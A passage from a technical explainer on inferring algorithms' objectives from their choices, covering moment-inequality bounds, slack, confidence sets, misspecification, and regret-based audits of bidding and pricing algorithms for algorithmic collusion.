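Averaging removes surprises, but not the effect of factors that the agent took into account and the auditor cannot see. Suppose the shop's algorithm maximizes only profit, so the true θ is zero. The unit cost is $5.80 on half the days, because of a supplier's rebate, and $8.20 on the others. The algorithm has each day's cost, but the auditor has only the $7 average. The most profitable price is $10 on low-cost days and $12 on high-cost days.

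| Limit on θ, assuming a cost of $7 | Days at $10 | Days at $12 | Average over all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower, from comparison with a price $1 higher | $1.00 | −$1.67 | −$0.33 |
| Upper, from comparison with a price $1 lower | $1.33 | $0.33 | $0.83 |

An auditor who examines only the days when the price is $10 wrongly concludes that the algorithm gives up profit for sales. The cost figure is right on average but too high for those days, because the algorithm charges $10 when its costs are low.

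Averaging the limits over all days solves the problem in this case. Every day enters the average, whatever the price, and each day's limit shifts by the difference between the hidden cost and $7. These differences cancel, and the resulting range includes zero. Pakes and colleagues dealt with hidden differences in the banks' costs in the same way, by comparing every bank with the same bank plus one machine. Ciliberto and Tamer instead assumed a distribution for the hidden factors in their airline model. They left out surprises because, as Ho and Rosen explain, airlines in a long-run equilibrium should have no reason to regret their entry decisions.

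When no comparison cancels out the hidden factor, an auditor can assume a limit on its size. Canay, Illanes and Velez (2023) did this in *A User's Guide for Inference in Models Defined by Moment Inequalities*, using a study of two drinks companies before Coca-Cola bought Energy Brands in 2007. The goal was to estimate the average fixed cost of offering a product in one city for one month. Each company probably avoided cities where its costs were unusually high, and the data do not show which cities those were.

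| Limit on the average hidden cost difference | Coca-Cola, 95% interval | Energy Brands, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $16,000 to $25,000 | −$1,000 to $17,900 |
| $500,000 | −$3,200 to $27,000 | No lower limit found, to $41,900 |
| $1,000,000 | −$31,800 to $32,200 | No lower limit found, to $71,900 |

When Canay and colleagues assume no hidden differences, the intervals barely overlap, and Coca-Cola's costs appear higher. When they allow for differences of up to $500,000, the data no longer support that comparison. They leave negative costs in the results to show the effect of the assumption, although a researcher could reasonably exclude them.

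Even a limit of $500,000 can leave information about costs of around $20,000, because hidden differences average to zero over all cities. If a company offers a product in only 1% of them, the average hidden difference in the other 99% cannot be far from zero, and the limit lowers the bottom of the range by only about $5,000. The most informative products are those that a company offers almost nowhere or almost everywhere.

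### Slack, and mistakes that resemble goals

All these comparisons assume that the agent makes the best choice on the information it has. Software may fall short of that because of limited training, crude approximations or bugs. Slack is the amount by which a choice may fall short of the best available one. Suppose the ranking platform's choices may be up to 0.1 points worse than the best, on its scale from 0 to 1. The two conditions on the engagement weight w become:

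0.3w − 0.4(1 − w) ≥ −0.1, so w ≥ 0.429

0.7(1 − w) − 0.2w ≥ −0.1, so w ≤ 0.889

The range was 0.571 to 0.778 without slack. With slack, it includes 0.5, so the auditor can no longer conclude that engagement has more than half the weight.

| Slack | Range for w |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571 to 0.778 |
| 0.05 | 0.500 to 0.833 |
| 0.1 | 0.429 to 0.889 |
| 0.2 | 0.286 to 1 |
| 0.4 | 0 to 1 |

The conclusion holds only if slack is below 0.05. At a slack of 0.4, the two choices rule out nothing. An unmeasured feature, such as novelty, that could add up to 0.1 to an item's lead would loosen the limits exactly as much as a slack of 0.1. An auditor therefore cannot tell from these choices whether the platform makes mistakes or pursues something the auditor has not measured.

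Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) makes a general version of this argument. It concerns inferring human preferences, but the reasoning also applies to software. The paper describes an agent as a reward function combined with a planner, the process that turns the reward into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. A platform with w = 0.2 cares mostly about user benefit and would lose 0.26 points by showing item A instead of item B. The auditor can therefore describe the platform as valuing engagement and choosing well, or as valuing benefit and choosing badly.

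More observations do not identify the objective, because some planner can account for any new choice as well. Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not identify it either, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any. One treats the agent as perfectly rational, with a reward for doing exactly what it does. Another gives the agent the opposite of the reward in the sensible explanation and assumes it always makes the worst choice by that reward. This predicts the same behaviour as the sensible explanation, but someone who acted on the reversed reward would do great harm.

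To avoid this problem, an auditor needs an assumption about how the agent departs from rationality, such as a limit on slack, and that assumption has to come from something other than the observed behaviour. If the auditor can defend a limit below 0.05, then engagement has more than half the weight, given the restriction to two measured ingredients with non-negative weights. For AI systems, evidence for a limit might come from training a similar system on a known objective and measuring how far its choices fall short. Such a test is rarely possible with people. It requires access to the system, however, and the shortfall might differ for the real objective.

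A stronger assumption is a formula for how often the agent makes mistakes. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies two players with opposed interests who choose better actions more often than worse ones. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(η × expected payoff), where a higher η means fewer mistakes. The logarithm of the ratio of two actions' probabilities then equals η times the difference in their expected payoffs, which turns the inequalities into equations. If the payoffs are weighted sums of known features, the equations have a single solution when there are as many independent equations as unknown weights.

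The formula gives very precise answers for the ranking platform. If the platform shows items like A over items like B 60% of the time, then w is 0.629 when η is 10 and 0.687 when η is 5. A second kind of pair with a different trade-off would determine η as well. But this precision depends on the formula's assumptions that the platform makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones and errs equally often in either direction. A platform with a consistent bias towards engagement would violate the second assumption.

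### From a sample to a confidence set

The limits described so far require known population averages. An auditor who has only a sample can test each candidate value and form a confidence set from those that are not rejected. For each candidate, the auditor calculates how far each inequality fails in the sample and divides that amount by its standard error. If the largest ratio exceeds a critical value, the auditor rejects the candidate.

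Suppose the auditor of the ranking platform has many pairs like A and B and many like C and D, with the same average trade-offs as before, and that each average has a standard error of 0.02. If w were 0.5, the items like A would have scored 0.05 below the items passed over, a shortfall of 2.5 standard errors. With two inequalities, a critical value of 1.96 keeps the chance of rejecting the true value to about 5% at most, so the auditor rejects 0.5. At w = 0.55 the shortfall is only 0.75 standard errors, so the auditor keeps that value in the confidence set, which runs from 0.515 to 0.821. With sixteen times as much data the set would run from 0.557 to 0.789, and with unlimited data it would shrink only to the identified set.

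The critical value of 1.96 allows for both inequalities equaling zero at the true w, which cannot be the case here. Near w = 0.52, items like C lead by more than 11 standard errors, so only the pairs like A and B could cause a false rejection. Canay and colleagues recommend a two-step method, by Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and Kato, that first sets aside inequalities that hold by a wide margin. Here it lowers the critical value to about 1.66 and narrows the set to values between 0.524 and 0.815.

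Adding inequalities can also widen the estimated interval. When Canay and colleagues used employment and income in each city as instruments, the number of inequalities rose from 55 to 220. The new inequalities added little information but raised the critical value. With hidden differences of up to $500,000, Coca-Cola's interval widened to between −$11,500 and $31,100. A bootstrap version of the method, which resamples the data to find the critical value, gave $4,300 to $23,300 both with and without the added inequalities.

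A 95% confidence set can be designed to contain either the true value or the whole identified set in at least 95% of samples. The lender's worst-case range for the default rate is 7% to 37%. With 1,000 applications, a confidence set for the true rate runs from about 5.7% to 39.5%, and one for the whole range runs from about 5.4% to 40.0%. The first is narrower because the true rate can be near only one end of such a wide range, and sampling error at the other end is very unlikely to make the set miss it.

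Canay and Shaikh (2016), in *Practical and Theoretical Advances in Inference for Partially Identified Models*, report that most research aims to cover the true value, since there is only one, although for some decisions it is better to cover the whole set. They also warn that coverage can fall short if the auditor simply extends each end by 1.645 standard errors, as in the first calculation for the lender. The resulting set covers the true value 95% of the time when the identified set is wide, but coverage can fall to 90% when the identified set is almost a single point, because an error at either end can then exclude the true value. A lender that approves nearly everyone would have such a narrow set. A larger sample may not fix this, since the identified set may be narrow relative to the sampling error at any sample size.

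Testing every candidate becomes impractical when there are many unknowns. Canay and colleagues tried 1,401 values for each company's cost, or about two million combinations for two companies. Six unknowns with as many values each would give more than seven quintillion combinations. Yet an auditor of a real ranking formula may care about only one of its weights.

The method in *Inference for Linear Conditional Moment Inequalities* (Andrews, Roth and Pakes, 2022) avoids most of this work when the other unknowns enter the inequalities as a weighted sum. For each candidate value of the weight of interest, a computer finds the values of the other weights that make the largest failure of the inequalities as small as possible. This is a linear program, so it remains fast even with many unknowns. If the largest failure is still too big, the auditor rejects the candidate. A ranking score has the required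 form if the auditor knows the features that the other weights multiply.

Andrews and colleagues offer three ways to set the critical value. The least favourable test treats every inequality as exactly zero, which makes it cautious when many inequalities hold easily. The conditional test uses only the inequalities that determine the result in the sample, but it may fail to reject a false candidate that violates several inequalities by similar amounts. The third test, which they recommend, is a hybrid of these two. In simulations based on a study of American truck manufacturers, with up to ten other unknowns, the hybrid rejected false values about as often as the better of the other two tests, or more often. It was sometimes over ten times faster than older methods that test all the unknowns together. The hybrid uses a fixed number of inequalities, which the auditor has to choose.

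### When the model is wrong

A wrong assumption can shift the limits on an objective so that no value satisfies them, or so that only a narrow range does and the true value lies outside it. The shop's hidden costs can cause either problem. If an auditor combines the limits from both kinds of day, θ must be at least $1 and at most $0.33, which is impossible. An auditor who sees only the days at $10 gets a range of $1 to $1.33, which excludes the true value, and may mistake its narrowness for strong evidence.

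The empty set is the less harmful result because it shows that something is wrong. Pakes and colleagues got one when they added the market's population, its number of banks and each bank's number of branches as instruments. No cost satisfied all the inequalities. The values that came closest were about $19,300 and $20,300, depending on how they treated banks without machines, and both are below the earlier lower limit. Sampling error alone can produce an empty set, because the highest of several estimated lower limits tends to be too high and the lowest of several upper limits too low. But a formal test rejected the model, which made them doubt these estimates.

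Such specification tests check whether sampling error could explain why no value fits. They cannot detect a wrong model if some value still fits, so the shop's range of $1 to $1.33 would pass. Canay and colleagues suspected a similar problem in their own results when they assumed no hidden cost differences. That assumption was the least plausible one they used, yet it produced the narrowest intervals.

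One common response to an empty set is to measure each candidate's failure relative to that of the best-fitting candidate. The set is then never empty, but this hides the warning that the model may be wrong, and it may not correct false precision. In the drinks study, it widened Coca-Cola's interval but left Energy Brands' at −$1,000 to $17,900. Donald Andrews and Soonwoo Kwon developed a more careful method. It relaxes the inequalities by the smallest amount that lets at least one value satisfy them all, and raises the critical value because that amount is an estimate. When Canay and colleagues applied it, Coca-Cola's interval covered every value they had considered, from −$40,000 to $100,000, and Energy Brands' ran from −$2,800 to $58,000. They caution that the smallest sufficient relaxation has no economic meaning and that the real error in the model could be larger.

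Outer sets use only some of the inequalities, so according to Molinari they are less able to reveal a wrong model. *Discordant Relaxations of Misspecified Models* (2020) proves that, in a common class of models, if no value satisfies all the inequalities, two researchers who each use a different selection can both obtain very narrow outer sets that contradict each other. An auditor who finds that an outer set contains only positive values should therefore check that the full set of inequalities has a solution before concluding anything about the sign.

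Researchers may also be tempted to choose instruments that give tighter limits. Canay and colleagues point out that a researcher can tighten a lower limit by concentrating on cities where the estimated gain from adding a product is high, but those may be the cities where the estimate is too high. They advise researchers to justify each instrument and to show how the results change as assumptions weaken. If no value fits, they prefer that the results table report "not available" rather than the value that comes closest to fitting.

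### All the payoffs that fit a two-player game

The methods described so far require the auditor to write down the objective with only a few unknowns. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, drop that requirement and ask how much data an observer needs to estimate the set of all payoff tables consistent with play. In their model, two players have n actions each, and each pair of actions gives each player a loss between −1 and 1. The players choose at random with fixed probabilities that form a Nash equilibrium, and the observer sees only their actions. An estimate is accurate to within ε if every table in the true set differs by at most ε in every entry from some table in the estimated set, and vice versa.

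If play is an exact equilibrium, no amount of data guarantees an accurate estimate. Barbara and colleagues show why with a player who has two actions and an opponent who always does the same thing. Suppose the player is a seller. If it always charges a low price, that price must cause no greater loss than the high one. If it instead charges the high price on one day in a million, the two prices must cause exactly the same loss, because players in an exact equilibrium randomise only between equally good actions.

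In the second case, an observer who watches for 10,000 days has a 99% chance of seeing only low prices, just as in the first case. But the two sets of payoffs are far apart. The first set includes a table with a loss of −1 at the low price and 1 at the high price, and every table in the second set differs from it by at least 1 in some entry. Watching for longer helps with this seller, but another seller could use the high price even more rarely.

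Barbara and colleagues calculated how many observations are needed in the hardest cases. In the table below, δ is the accepted chance of failure, and the formulas leave out constant factors.

| Assumption about play | Observations needed |
|---|---|
| Exact equilibrium | No finite number is always enough |
| Exact equilibrium, and each action in use has probability at least p | log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − p)) + (n + log(1/δ)) / ε² |
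| Each player is within α of its best result | (n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²α) |

In the second row, the first term is the data needed to see every action the players use, and the second is the data needed to estimate how often they use each one. A simple procedure achieves these rates, up to logarithmic factors in the second row and for small ε in the third. It treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities and returns every payoff table for which they would be an equilibrium. Linear inequalities describe that set, so it is easy to compute with.

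Allowing slack of α removes the sudden jump between the two sets. Suppose α is 0.2. If the seller never charges the high price, the payoff from the low price may be up to 0.2 below the payoff from the high price. If the seller charges the high price 5% of the time, this limit rises to 0.21. An observer who confuses the two sellers therefore doesn't make a large error about their payoffs. Even an observer who believes that play is exactly optimal could estimate this larger set, since it also contains the true payoffs.

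A small α still requires many observations. Halving α doubles the number needed, and halving ε quadruples it. The difficulty comes from actions that a player uses with a probability close to α, because a slight change in their frequency changes how much better or worse those actions could be. A larger α requires less data but lets more payoffs into the set, including some under which the seller's usual price is the worse one.

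These results describe the worst case, and particular games may need less data. They also assume that the players' probabilities never change and that each round is independent of the last. Pricing algorithms that respond to yesterday's prices or are still learning do not meet these assumptions. Barbara and colleagues leave to future research the case of players who learn by reducing their regret.

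## Regret tests for bidding and pricing algorithms

Software that is still learning may make some very poor choices, so a limit on the slack in each choice would have to be loose. An auditor can instead limit the average loss over a long period. In research on learning, regret is how much more an agent would have earned, in hindsight, if it had acted in a specified other way. Many standard learning algorithms provably achieve low regret whatever their rivals do.

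### Two kinds of regret

Suppose an agent takes action a_t in round t, and u_t(z) is what action z would have earned in that round, given what everyone else did. Regret against a fixed action compares the agent's average earnings with those of the best single action:

fixed-action regret = largest average of u_t(z) − u_t(a_t), over all actions z

Calibrated regret allows a separate replacement for each action. If a rule σ replaces action a with σ(a) every time the agent took a, then:

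calibrated regret = largest average of u_t(σ(a_t)) − u_t(a_t), over all rules σ

Researchers also call fixed-action regret "external" or "best-in-hindsight" regret, and they call calibrated regret "swap" or "internal" regret. Calibrated regret is always at least as large as fixed-action regret, because a rule may replace every action with the same one. It is also never negative, because a rule may leave every action unchanged. Fixed-action regret can be negative if the agent varies its actions well.

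An example in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) shows why the difference matters. Two sellers offer similar goods to a stream of buyers. Each buyer's value for each good is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer chooses the good whose value exceeds its price by more, or buys nothing if neither good is worth more than its price. Seller 1 has a cost of 0.1 and Seller 2 a cost of 0.2. If they compete, they charge about 0.50 and 0.55. Suppose instead that Seller 2 always charges 0.66. Seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both goods at less than 0.5, and charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66.

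Seller 1 then earns an average of 0.178 per buyer. It would have earned 0.177 at the best single price, about 0.52, so its fixed-action regret is slightly negative. But if it had kept the discount and charged 0.52 whenever it charged 0.66, it would have earned 0.197. Its calibrated regret is therefore 0.019, or about 11% of its profit. Fixed-action regret doesn't show this loss because the gain from the discount offsets the loss from failing to undercut Seller 2.

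### Every value and regret that fit the data

Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, used fixed-action regret to study advertisers on a search engine. An advertiser bids for a place beside the search results and pays when someone clicks. The search engine knows the bids but not v, the value of a click to the advertiser, which the method assumes is constant. For any other fixed bid z, let Δx(z) be the change in average clicks and Δp(z) the change in average payment if the advertiser had always bid z. The advertiser's regret is at most r if, for every z:

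v·Δx(z) − Δp(z) ≤ r

The rationalizable set contains every pair of v and r that satisfies all these conditions. To compute it, an auditor needs the auction records to work out what each alternative bid would have won, but doesn't need to know how the advertiser's software learns or what it predicted about its rivals.

Suppose there are only two alternatives, one higher bid and one lower.

| Alternative | Change in clicks, Δx | Change in payment, Δp | Limit on v |
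|---|---|---|---|
| Bid higher | 0.2 | 0.04 | v ≤ 0.2 + 5r |
| Bid lower | −0.2 | −0.08 | v ≥ 0.4 − 5r |

Bidding higher would have bought extra clicks at 0.20 each, so zero regret requires the advertiser's value per click, v, to be at most 0.20. Bidding lower would have saved 0.40 for each click lost, so zero regret also requires v to be at least 0.40. No value of v meets both conditions. Bids that move up and down can produce this pattern, because the advertiser buys expensive clicks at some times and misses cheap ones at others.

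The two limits, 0.4 − 5r and 0.2 + 5r, meet at r = 0.02, where the only possible value is 0.3. No value is consistent with the play if regret is below 0.02.

| Largest regret allowed | Range for v |
|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | None |
| 0.02 | 0.30 |
| 0.03 | 0.25 to 0.35 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 to 0.45 |

An auditor who reports a value of 0.3 assumes that the advertiser's regret was as low as the data permit. An advertiser with a value of 0.4 and a regret of 0.04 would fit the same records. As with slack, the limit on regret has to come from outside the records, and for some algorithms a mathematical guarantee can provide it.

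Dropping the equilibrium assumption requires little extra data. If the click and payment curves are fairly smooth, the error in the estimated set shrinks at a rate of (log N / N)^(1/3), where N is the number of sampled auctions. According to Nekipelov and colleagues, an earlier method that assumed equilibrium had an only slightly faster rate of (1/N)^(1/3).

### Advertisers on Bing and bidders in a laboratory

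Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data on nine advertising accounts on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. All nine were in the same industry and changed their bids often, some several times an hour, which suggests that software set the bids. For each listing, the researchers chose the value that minimized regret, measured as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned.

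The bids on about 30% of an account's listings could be explained with almost no regret. For the other 70%, the smallest possible regret was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40%. Bids averaged about 60% of the inferred values. Nekipelov and colleagues suggest that bidding on the listings with high regret was still in a learning phase. But an advertiser whose value changed during the week would also appear to have regret, and the researchers suspect this happened with a few listings whose bids seemed to exceed their value. Nobody outside the firms knew the true values, so these data cannot show whether the estimates were right.

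Nisan and Noti (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, could check this because they had assigned the values themselves. They recruited 120 people, in groups of five, for simulated advertising auctions that ran every second for 25 minutes. Each person had a value between 21 and 45 coins per click and could change their bid at any time. Half the groups played under a payment rule that makes it best to bid one's true value. The others played under a rule common on search engines, where each advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have kept its position.

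| Payment rule | Method of estimating values | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| True value is the best bid | Smallest regret | 23.37% |
| True value is the best bid | Average bid | 23.38% |
| Search-engine rule | Smallest regret | 25.51% |
| Search-engine rule | Best response to the spread of rivals' bids | 28.94% |
| Search-engine rule | Equilibrium in each auction | 30.60% |

The regret method was therefore at least as accurate as methods with stronger assumptions. Under the search-engine rule, however, only its advantage over the last method was statistically significant. The players never settled into an equilibrium and changed their bids more often as the session went on.

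All the methods were inaccurate for players with low values. Players with the highest value lost less than 6% of what the best fixed bid would have earned them, but players with the lowest value lost more than half, because they bid too much. Under the search-engine rule, the regret method overestimated the values of these low-value players by 37% on average. An auditor who assumed that they had low regret would have ruled out their true values. Their mistakes looked like a different objective, the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described. Nisan and Noti got better estimates by averaging over all possible values, with more weight on those that implied less regret, than by choosing the value that implied the least regret.

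This experiment involved people, and software may not share their tendency to overbid when losing. Software designers can also sometimes prove a limit on an algorithm's regret, which nobody can do for a person.

### An audit of a seller whose cost is unknown

Hartline, Long and Zhang applied the same reasoning to auditing pricing algorithms. The unknown is now the seller's cost per unit, which they assume stays the same. They consider a seller non-collusive if its prices are close to the best response to the market it faces, whatever the other sellers do. Such a seller's calibrated regret should approach zero as it gains experience. Some screens for procurement cartels use related reasoning.

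The audit uses calibrated regret because sellers may legitimately share information. Every hotel in a business district knows that demand is higher during the week, so their prices rise and fall together without collusion. The audit allows this but checks whether each price was the best one for the occasions when the seller used it. If all sellers have vanishing calibrated regret, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium, in which no seller could gain by replacing any of its prices with another.

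A regulator may know only a range for the seller's cost. Plausible calibrated regret is the lowest calibrated regret the seller would have at any cost in that range, and the seller passes if this is low enough. Suppose in the earlier example Seller 1 no longer recognises low-value buyers, and both sellers charge everyone 0.66.

| Assumed cost of Seller 1 | Best price against a rival at 0.66 | Regret from charging 0.66 |
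|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (true cost) | 0.52 | 0.019 |
| 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.008 |
| 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.002 |
| 0.38 | 0.66 | 0 |

If the regulator knows the seller's cost is between 0.05 and 0.15, the plausible regret is 0.013. If costs up to 0.40 are plausible, the plausible regret is zero, and the seller looks like an honest competitor with a high cost.

The regulator also needs to know how much the seller would have sold at other prices. To estimate this, Hartline and colleagues require the seller's algorithm to choose prices partly at random. In each round, the seller must log the probability the algorithm gave each price, the price it drew and the quantity sold. If the algorithm gave a price a 5% chance and sold one unit at it, the auditor counts 20 units for that price in that round, and zero in rounds when the algorithm drew another price. These figures are badly wrong for any single round but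 correct on average. The seller does not have to disclose its code, and can adapt most good algorithms to meet the requirement by charging a random price in a small share of rounds.

The auditor estimates calibrated regret at each plausible cost, takes the lowest figure and adds a margin for sampling error. The seller passes if the total is at most 2r, where r is a target set by the regulator. With enough data, a seller with true regret of at most r will pass with high probability, and a seller with plausible regret of at least 2r will fail with high probability. The following number of rounds is enough:

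T = 2 log(2k²/α) × (k·p_max/r)² × (1/π + 1)²

Here k is the number of possible prices, p_max is the highest of them, α is the accepted chance of error and π is the smallest probability the algorithm ever gives a price. With ten prices up to 1, each used at least 1% of the time, and a 5% chance of error, a target of 0.05 requires about 6.8 billion rounds. A target of 0.01 requires 25 times as many. Raising π reduces the number of rounds needed, but random prices lose money, which adds to the seller's regret.

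Most markets fall far short of these numbers, which come from a worst-case guarantee. An estimate may be fairly accurate with much less data, but then the regulator cannot rely on the guarantee. The researchers recommend the audit for online markets with very frequent sales and leave reducing the data requirement as an open problem.

### Two ways to pass with high prices

Hartline, Long and Zhang concede that a seller can pass while charging more than the competitive price if it acts as though its costs are higher than they are, or if it ignores information that would have led it to charge less. For example, a seller that could recognise low-value buyers might charge everyone the same price. Calibrated regret only considers replacing that price for every buyer, so it omits what the seller lost by not offering some of them discounts. The authors argue that regulators already face both problems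 with human sellers, since regulators cannot see what a seller knows or what its true costs are.

A seller can pass in the first way without lying about its costs. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows this in a simulation. Two sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 used Q-learning, a common method that learns the long-run value of each action from experience, and both algorithms had the correct costs. After a million rounds they usually charged 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable equilibrium. Seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but only 0.003 at a cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, it would fail if the regulator knew its cost and pass if the regulator considered 0.3 plausible.

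That comparison leaves out the margin for sampling error. With 19 prices and 1% of rounds used for experiments, the formal margin would be about 150, although profit per round cannot exceed 1. Even a seller that priced perfectly could not have passed the full test on these data.

Hartline and colleagues suggest that the regulator investigate what costs are reasonable in the market before applying the test. A company that supplies pricing software to many sellers could also be required to log the costs each seller entered. These logs would narrow the range, but the audit would then depend on more than outcomes.

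### When the seller never tried some prices

The original audit works only if the algorithm gives every price some chance of being chosen in every round. Sellers often avoid certain prices, such as $3.00 when they prefer $2.99, and may have good reasons for never trying others. The 2025 paper therefore replaced the estimate of regret with pessimistic regret, the highest calibrated regret consistent with the seller's records.

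The auditor's only assumption about untried prices is that a seller never sells more by charging more. Sales at an untried price therefore can't exceed sales at the nearest lower price that had some chance of being chosen in that round. If no lower price had a chance, the auditor assumes that every buyer would have bought.

Suppose a seller with a cost of 0.1 faces a rival that charges 0.66, and can charge 0.40, 0.50, 0.55 or 0.60. It nearly always charges 0.50, occasionally charges 0.60, and never charges 0.40 or 0.55. At 0.50 it sells to 44% of buyers and earns an average profit of 0.177, which is the most it could earn with these four prices.

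| Untried price | True share of buyers | Share the auditor assumes | Profit the auditor assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 54% | 100% | 0.300 |
| 0.55 | 39% | 44% | 0.199 |

The seller's pessimistic regret is about 0.12, because the auditor cannot rule out that everyone would have bought at 0.40. If the algorithm charges 0.40 with a small probability in each round, the auditor can see from the records that this price earns less, and the pessimistic regret falls to about 0.02. If the algorithm also experiments with 0.55, the seller can show that its regret is close to zero.

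A competitive seller can therefore fail the test because it has produced too little evidence. Hartline and colleagues accept this because they think sellers should have to show that they compete. They also proved that any test more lenient about untried prices could not reliably fail sellers with high regret.

The auditor uses the upper end of the identified range for regret when demand is unknown and the lower end when cost is unknown, so uncertainty about demand hurts the seller and uncertainty about cost helps it. This is reasonable if the seller can easily experiment with prices, but it gives the seller no reason to help the regulator learn its costs.

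The 2025 paper also relaxed the logging requirement. If an algorithm changes its pricing slowly, the auditor can use how often it charged each price over a period instead of the exact probabilities.

### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) showed in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that prices can approach the monopoly level even when neither seller's algorithm contains a threat. Economists usually explain collusion through threats of punishment, where each seller keeps its price high because it expects a price war if it cuts. In the paper's model, the first seller adopts a no-regret algorithm, whose average fixed-action regret shrinks towards zero. The second seller then looks for a profitable way to price against it.

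For example, suppose two sellers compete for buyers who always choose the cheaper one, will pay up to 100 cents, and cost nothing to serve. Competition would push prices down to 2 cents or less. But the second seller charges either 49 or 100 cents each day, at random with equal probability. The first seller could earn 48 cents a day by charging 48 and winning every day, or an average of 49.5 cents by charging 99 and winning half the time. A no-regret algorithm will therefore learn to charge close to 99. Buyers then pay 74 cents on average, and the second seller earns 24.5 cents a day without ever responding to its rival's price.

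Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that something similar happens with any no-regret algorithm, including those with low calibrated regret, as long as the second seller earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random. Both sellers then earn a fixed share of the monopoly revenue. The shares in their proofs are small, but their numerical results suggest that prices reach at least 74% of the monopoly level. If the first seller's algorithm has low calibrated regret, the second seller can also use a fixed mix of prices such that neither seller would gain by changing its algorithm.

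Hartline and colleagues replied in 2025 that their audit would catch the second seller. With its rival at 99 cents, that seller could have charged 98 every day, so its regret is 73.5 cents a day. It doesn't charge 98 because the first seller would soon learn to undercut it. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues agree that high prices of this kind cannot last if both sellers have low calibrated regret. An audit therefore has to cover every seller in the market, because the first seller passes even though it earns twice as much from the high prices as the second.

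It is less clear that a regulator should forbid what the second seller does. That seller anticipates how a competitor will react, as most businesses do. In a 1988 case, Judge Stephen Breyer asked how a court could order a firm to set prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions. Hartline, Long and Zhang accept that their standard rules out algorithms that plan for such reactions, and they regard the resulting high prices as collusion. US antitrust law generally requires evidence of an agreement, so applying this standard would require new rules.

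Auditing every seller separately may also not be enough. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) finds that audits of one agent at a time miss some coordination across agents.

### Which kind of regret a regulator should require

*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) proposes that regulators require vanishing calibrated regret, and mentions fixed-action regret as a weaker alternative. More algorithms would pass the weaker standard, but it allows much higher prices. In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) proved that two algorithms with vanishing fixed-action regret can sustain arbitrarily high prices in a standard market model where buyers must buy from one of two sellers. Hartline and colleagues had already constructed a market in which one seller induces the other, a common type of learning algorithm, to set high prices in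 a large share of rounds. Both sellers have vanishing fixed-action regret and earn more than in any correlated equilibrium, even though neither has private information about buyers.

Some algorithms that meet the weaker standard do not behave this way. When Nisan and Zerah ran two popular ones against each other, prices fell to the competitive level. They attribute this to domination avoidance, the property of almost never using an action that has done worse than some particular alternative in nearly every past round. Very high prices do worse than slightly lower ones whatever the rival charges, so both algorithms stop using them. The next highest prices then do worse in nearly every round, and so on until only prices near the competitive level remain. All algorithms with vanishing calibrated regret have this property, and so do many others.

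In well-known simulations by Calvano and colleagues, Q-learning sellers typically captured about 70% of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing. Their algorithms remembered the last prices and gave weight to future profits, so they could learn that a price cut today leads to lower profits later. Nisan and Zerah see this foresight as the main limit of their result, because any sufficiently capable agent can make the same calculation. Q-learning sellers can also overcharge without foresight. Those in the 2025 audit simulation had no memory of past prices, and charged too much because their estimates of each price's value were inaccurate.

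A standard based on calibrated regret may also conflict with rules against sharing information. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, asked whether algorithms could learn to compete without producing any information that a rival could profit from. They proved that for any algorithm with vanishing calibrated regret, and a broad class of opponents that adjust gradually, there are games in which this is impossible. They conclude that recent laws in California and New York, which they interpret as attempts to suppress implicit communication between algorithms, work against competitive learning. But the theorem shows only that such games exist, not that ordinary pricing markets are among them, so a ban on sharing might still do little harm in a particular market.

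### Auditing a pricing policy directly

A regulator with more access can test what an algorithm would do in situations that never arose. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, August 2026) proposes an audit for regulators who can query a fixed copy of each firm's pricing policy. The regulator does not need the code, the training data, or information about costs and demand. This avoids the main weakness of the regret audit, which a seller can pass by appearing to have high costs.

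The regulator enters every possible combination of recent prices and records what the firms would charge next. This produces a strategy graph, in which each point is a combination of prices and an arrow leads from it to the next one. From any point, the arrows eventually lead to prices that repeat.

With two firms and three possible prices, the graph has nine points. If the firms compete, all nine can lead directly to the low price. If they collude at a high price, a deviation typically leads to a round of low prices as punishment, then back to the high price. Most return paths therefore pass through the same point. Eschenbaum and Meylahn measured this pattern in all 101 equilibria of the three-price game, then in 1,800 simulations of Q-learning with fifteen prices.

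| Feature of the graph | Average in competitive equilibria | Average in fully collusive equilibria | Correlation with collusive profit in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest number of points that return through a single point | 1.0 | 7.5 | 0.67 |
| Arrows leading directly to the final prices | 6.8 | 2.5 | −0.67 |
| Average number of steps to the final prices | 0.85 | 1.96 | 0.57 |

The first correlation was 0.73 when the algorithms gave future profits a lot of weight, but only 0.06 when they gave them little weight and hardly ever colluded. The first two features also remained informative when the researchers used a different learning algorithm and when they paired policies that had not trained together, although this pairing usually ended the collusion.

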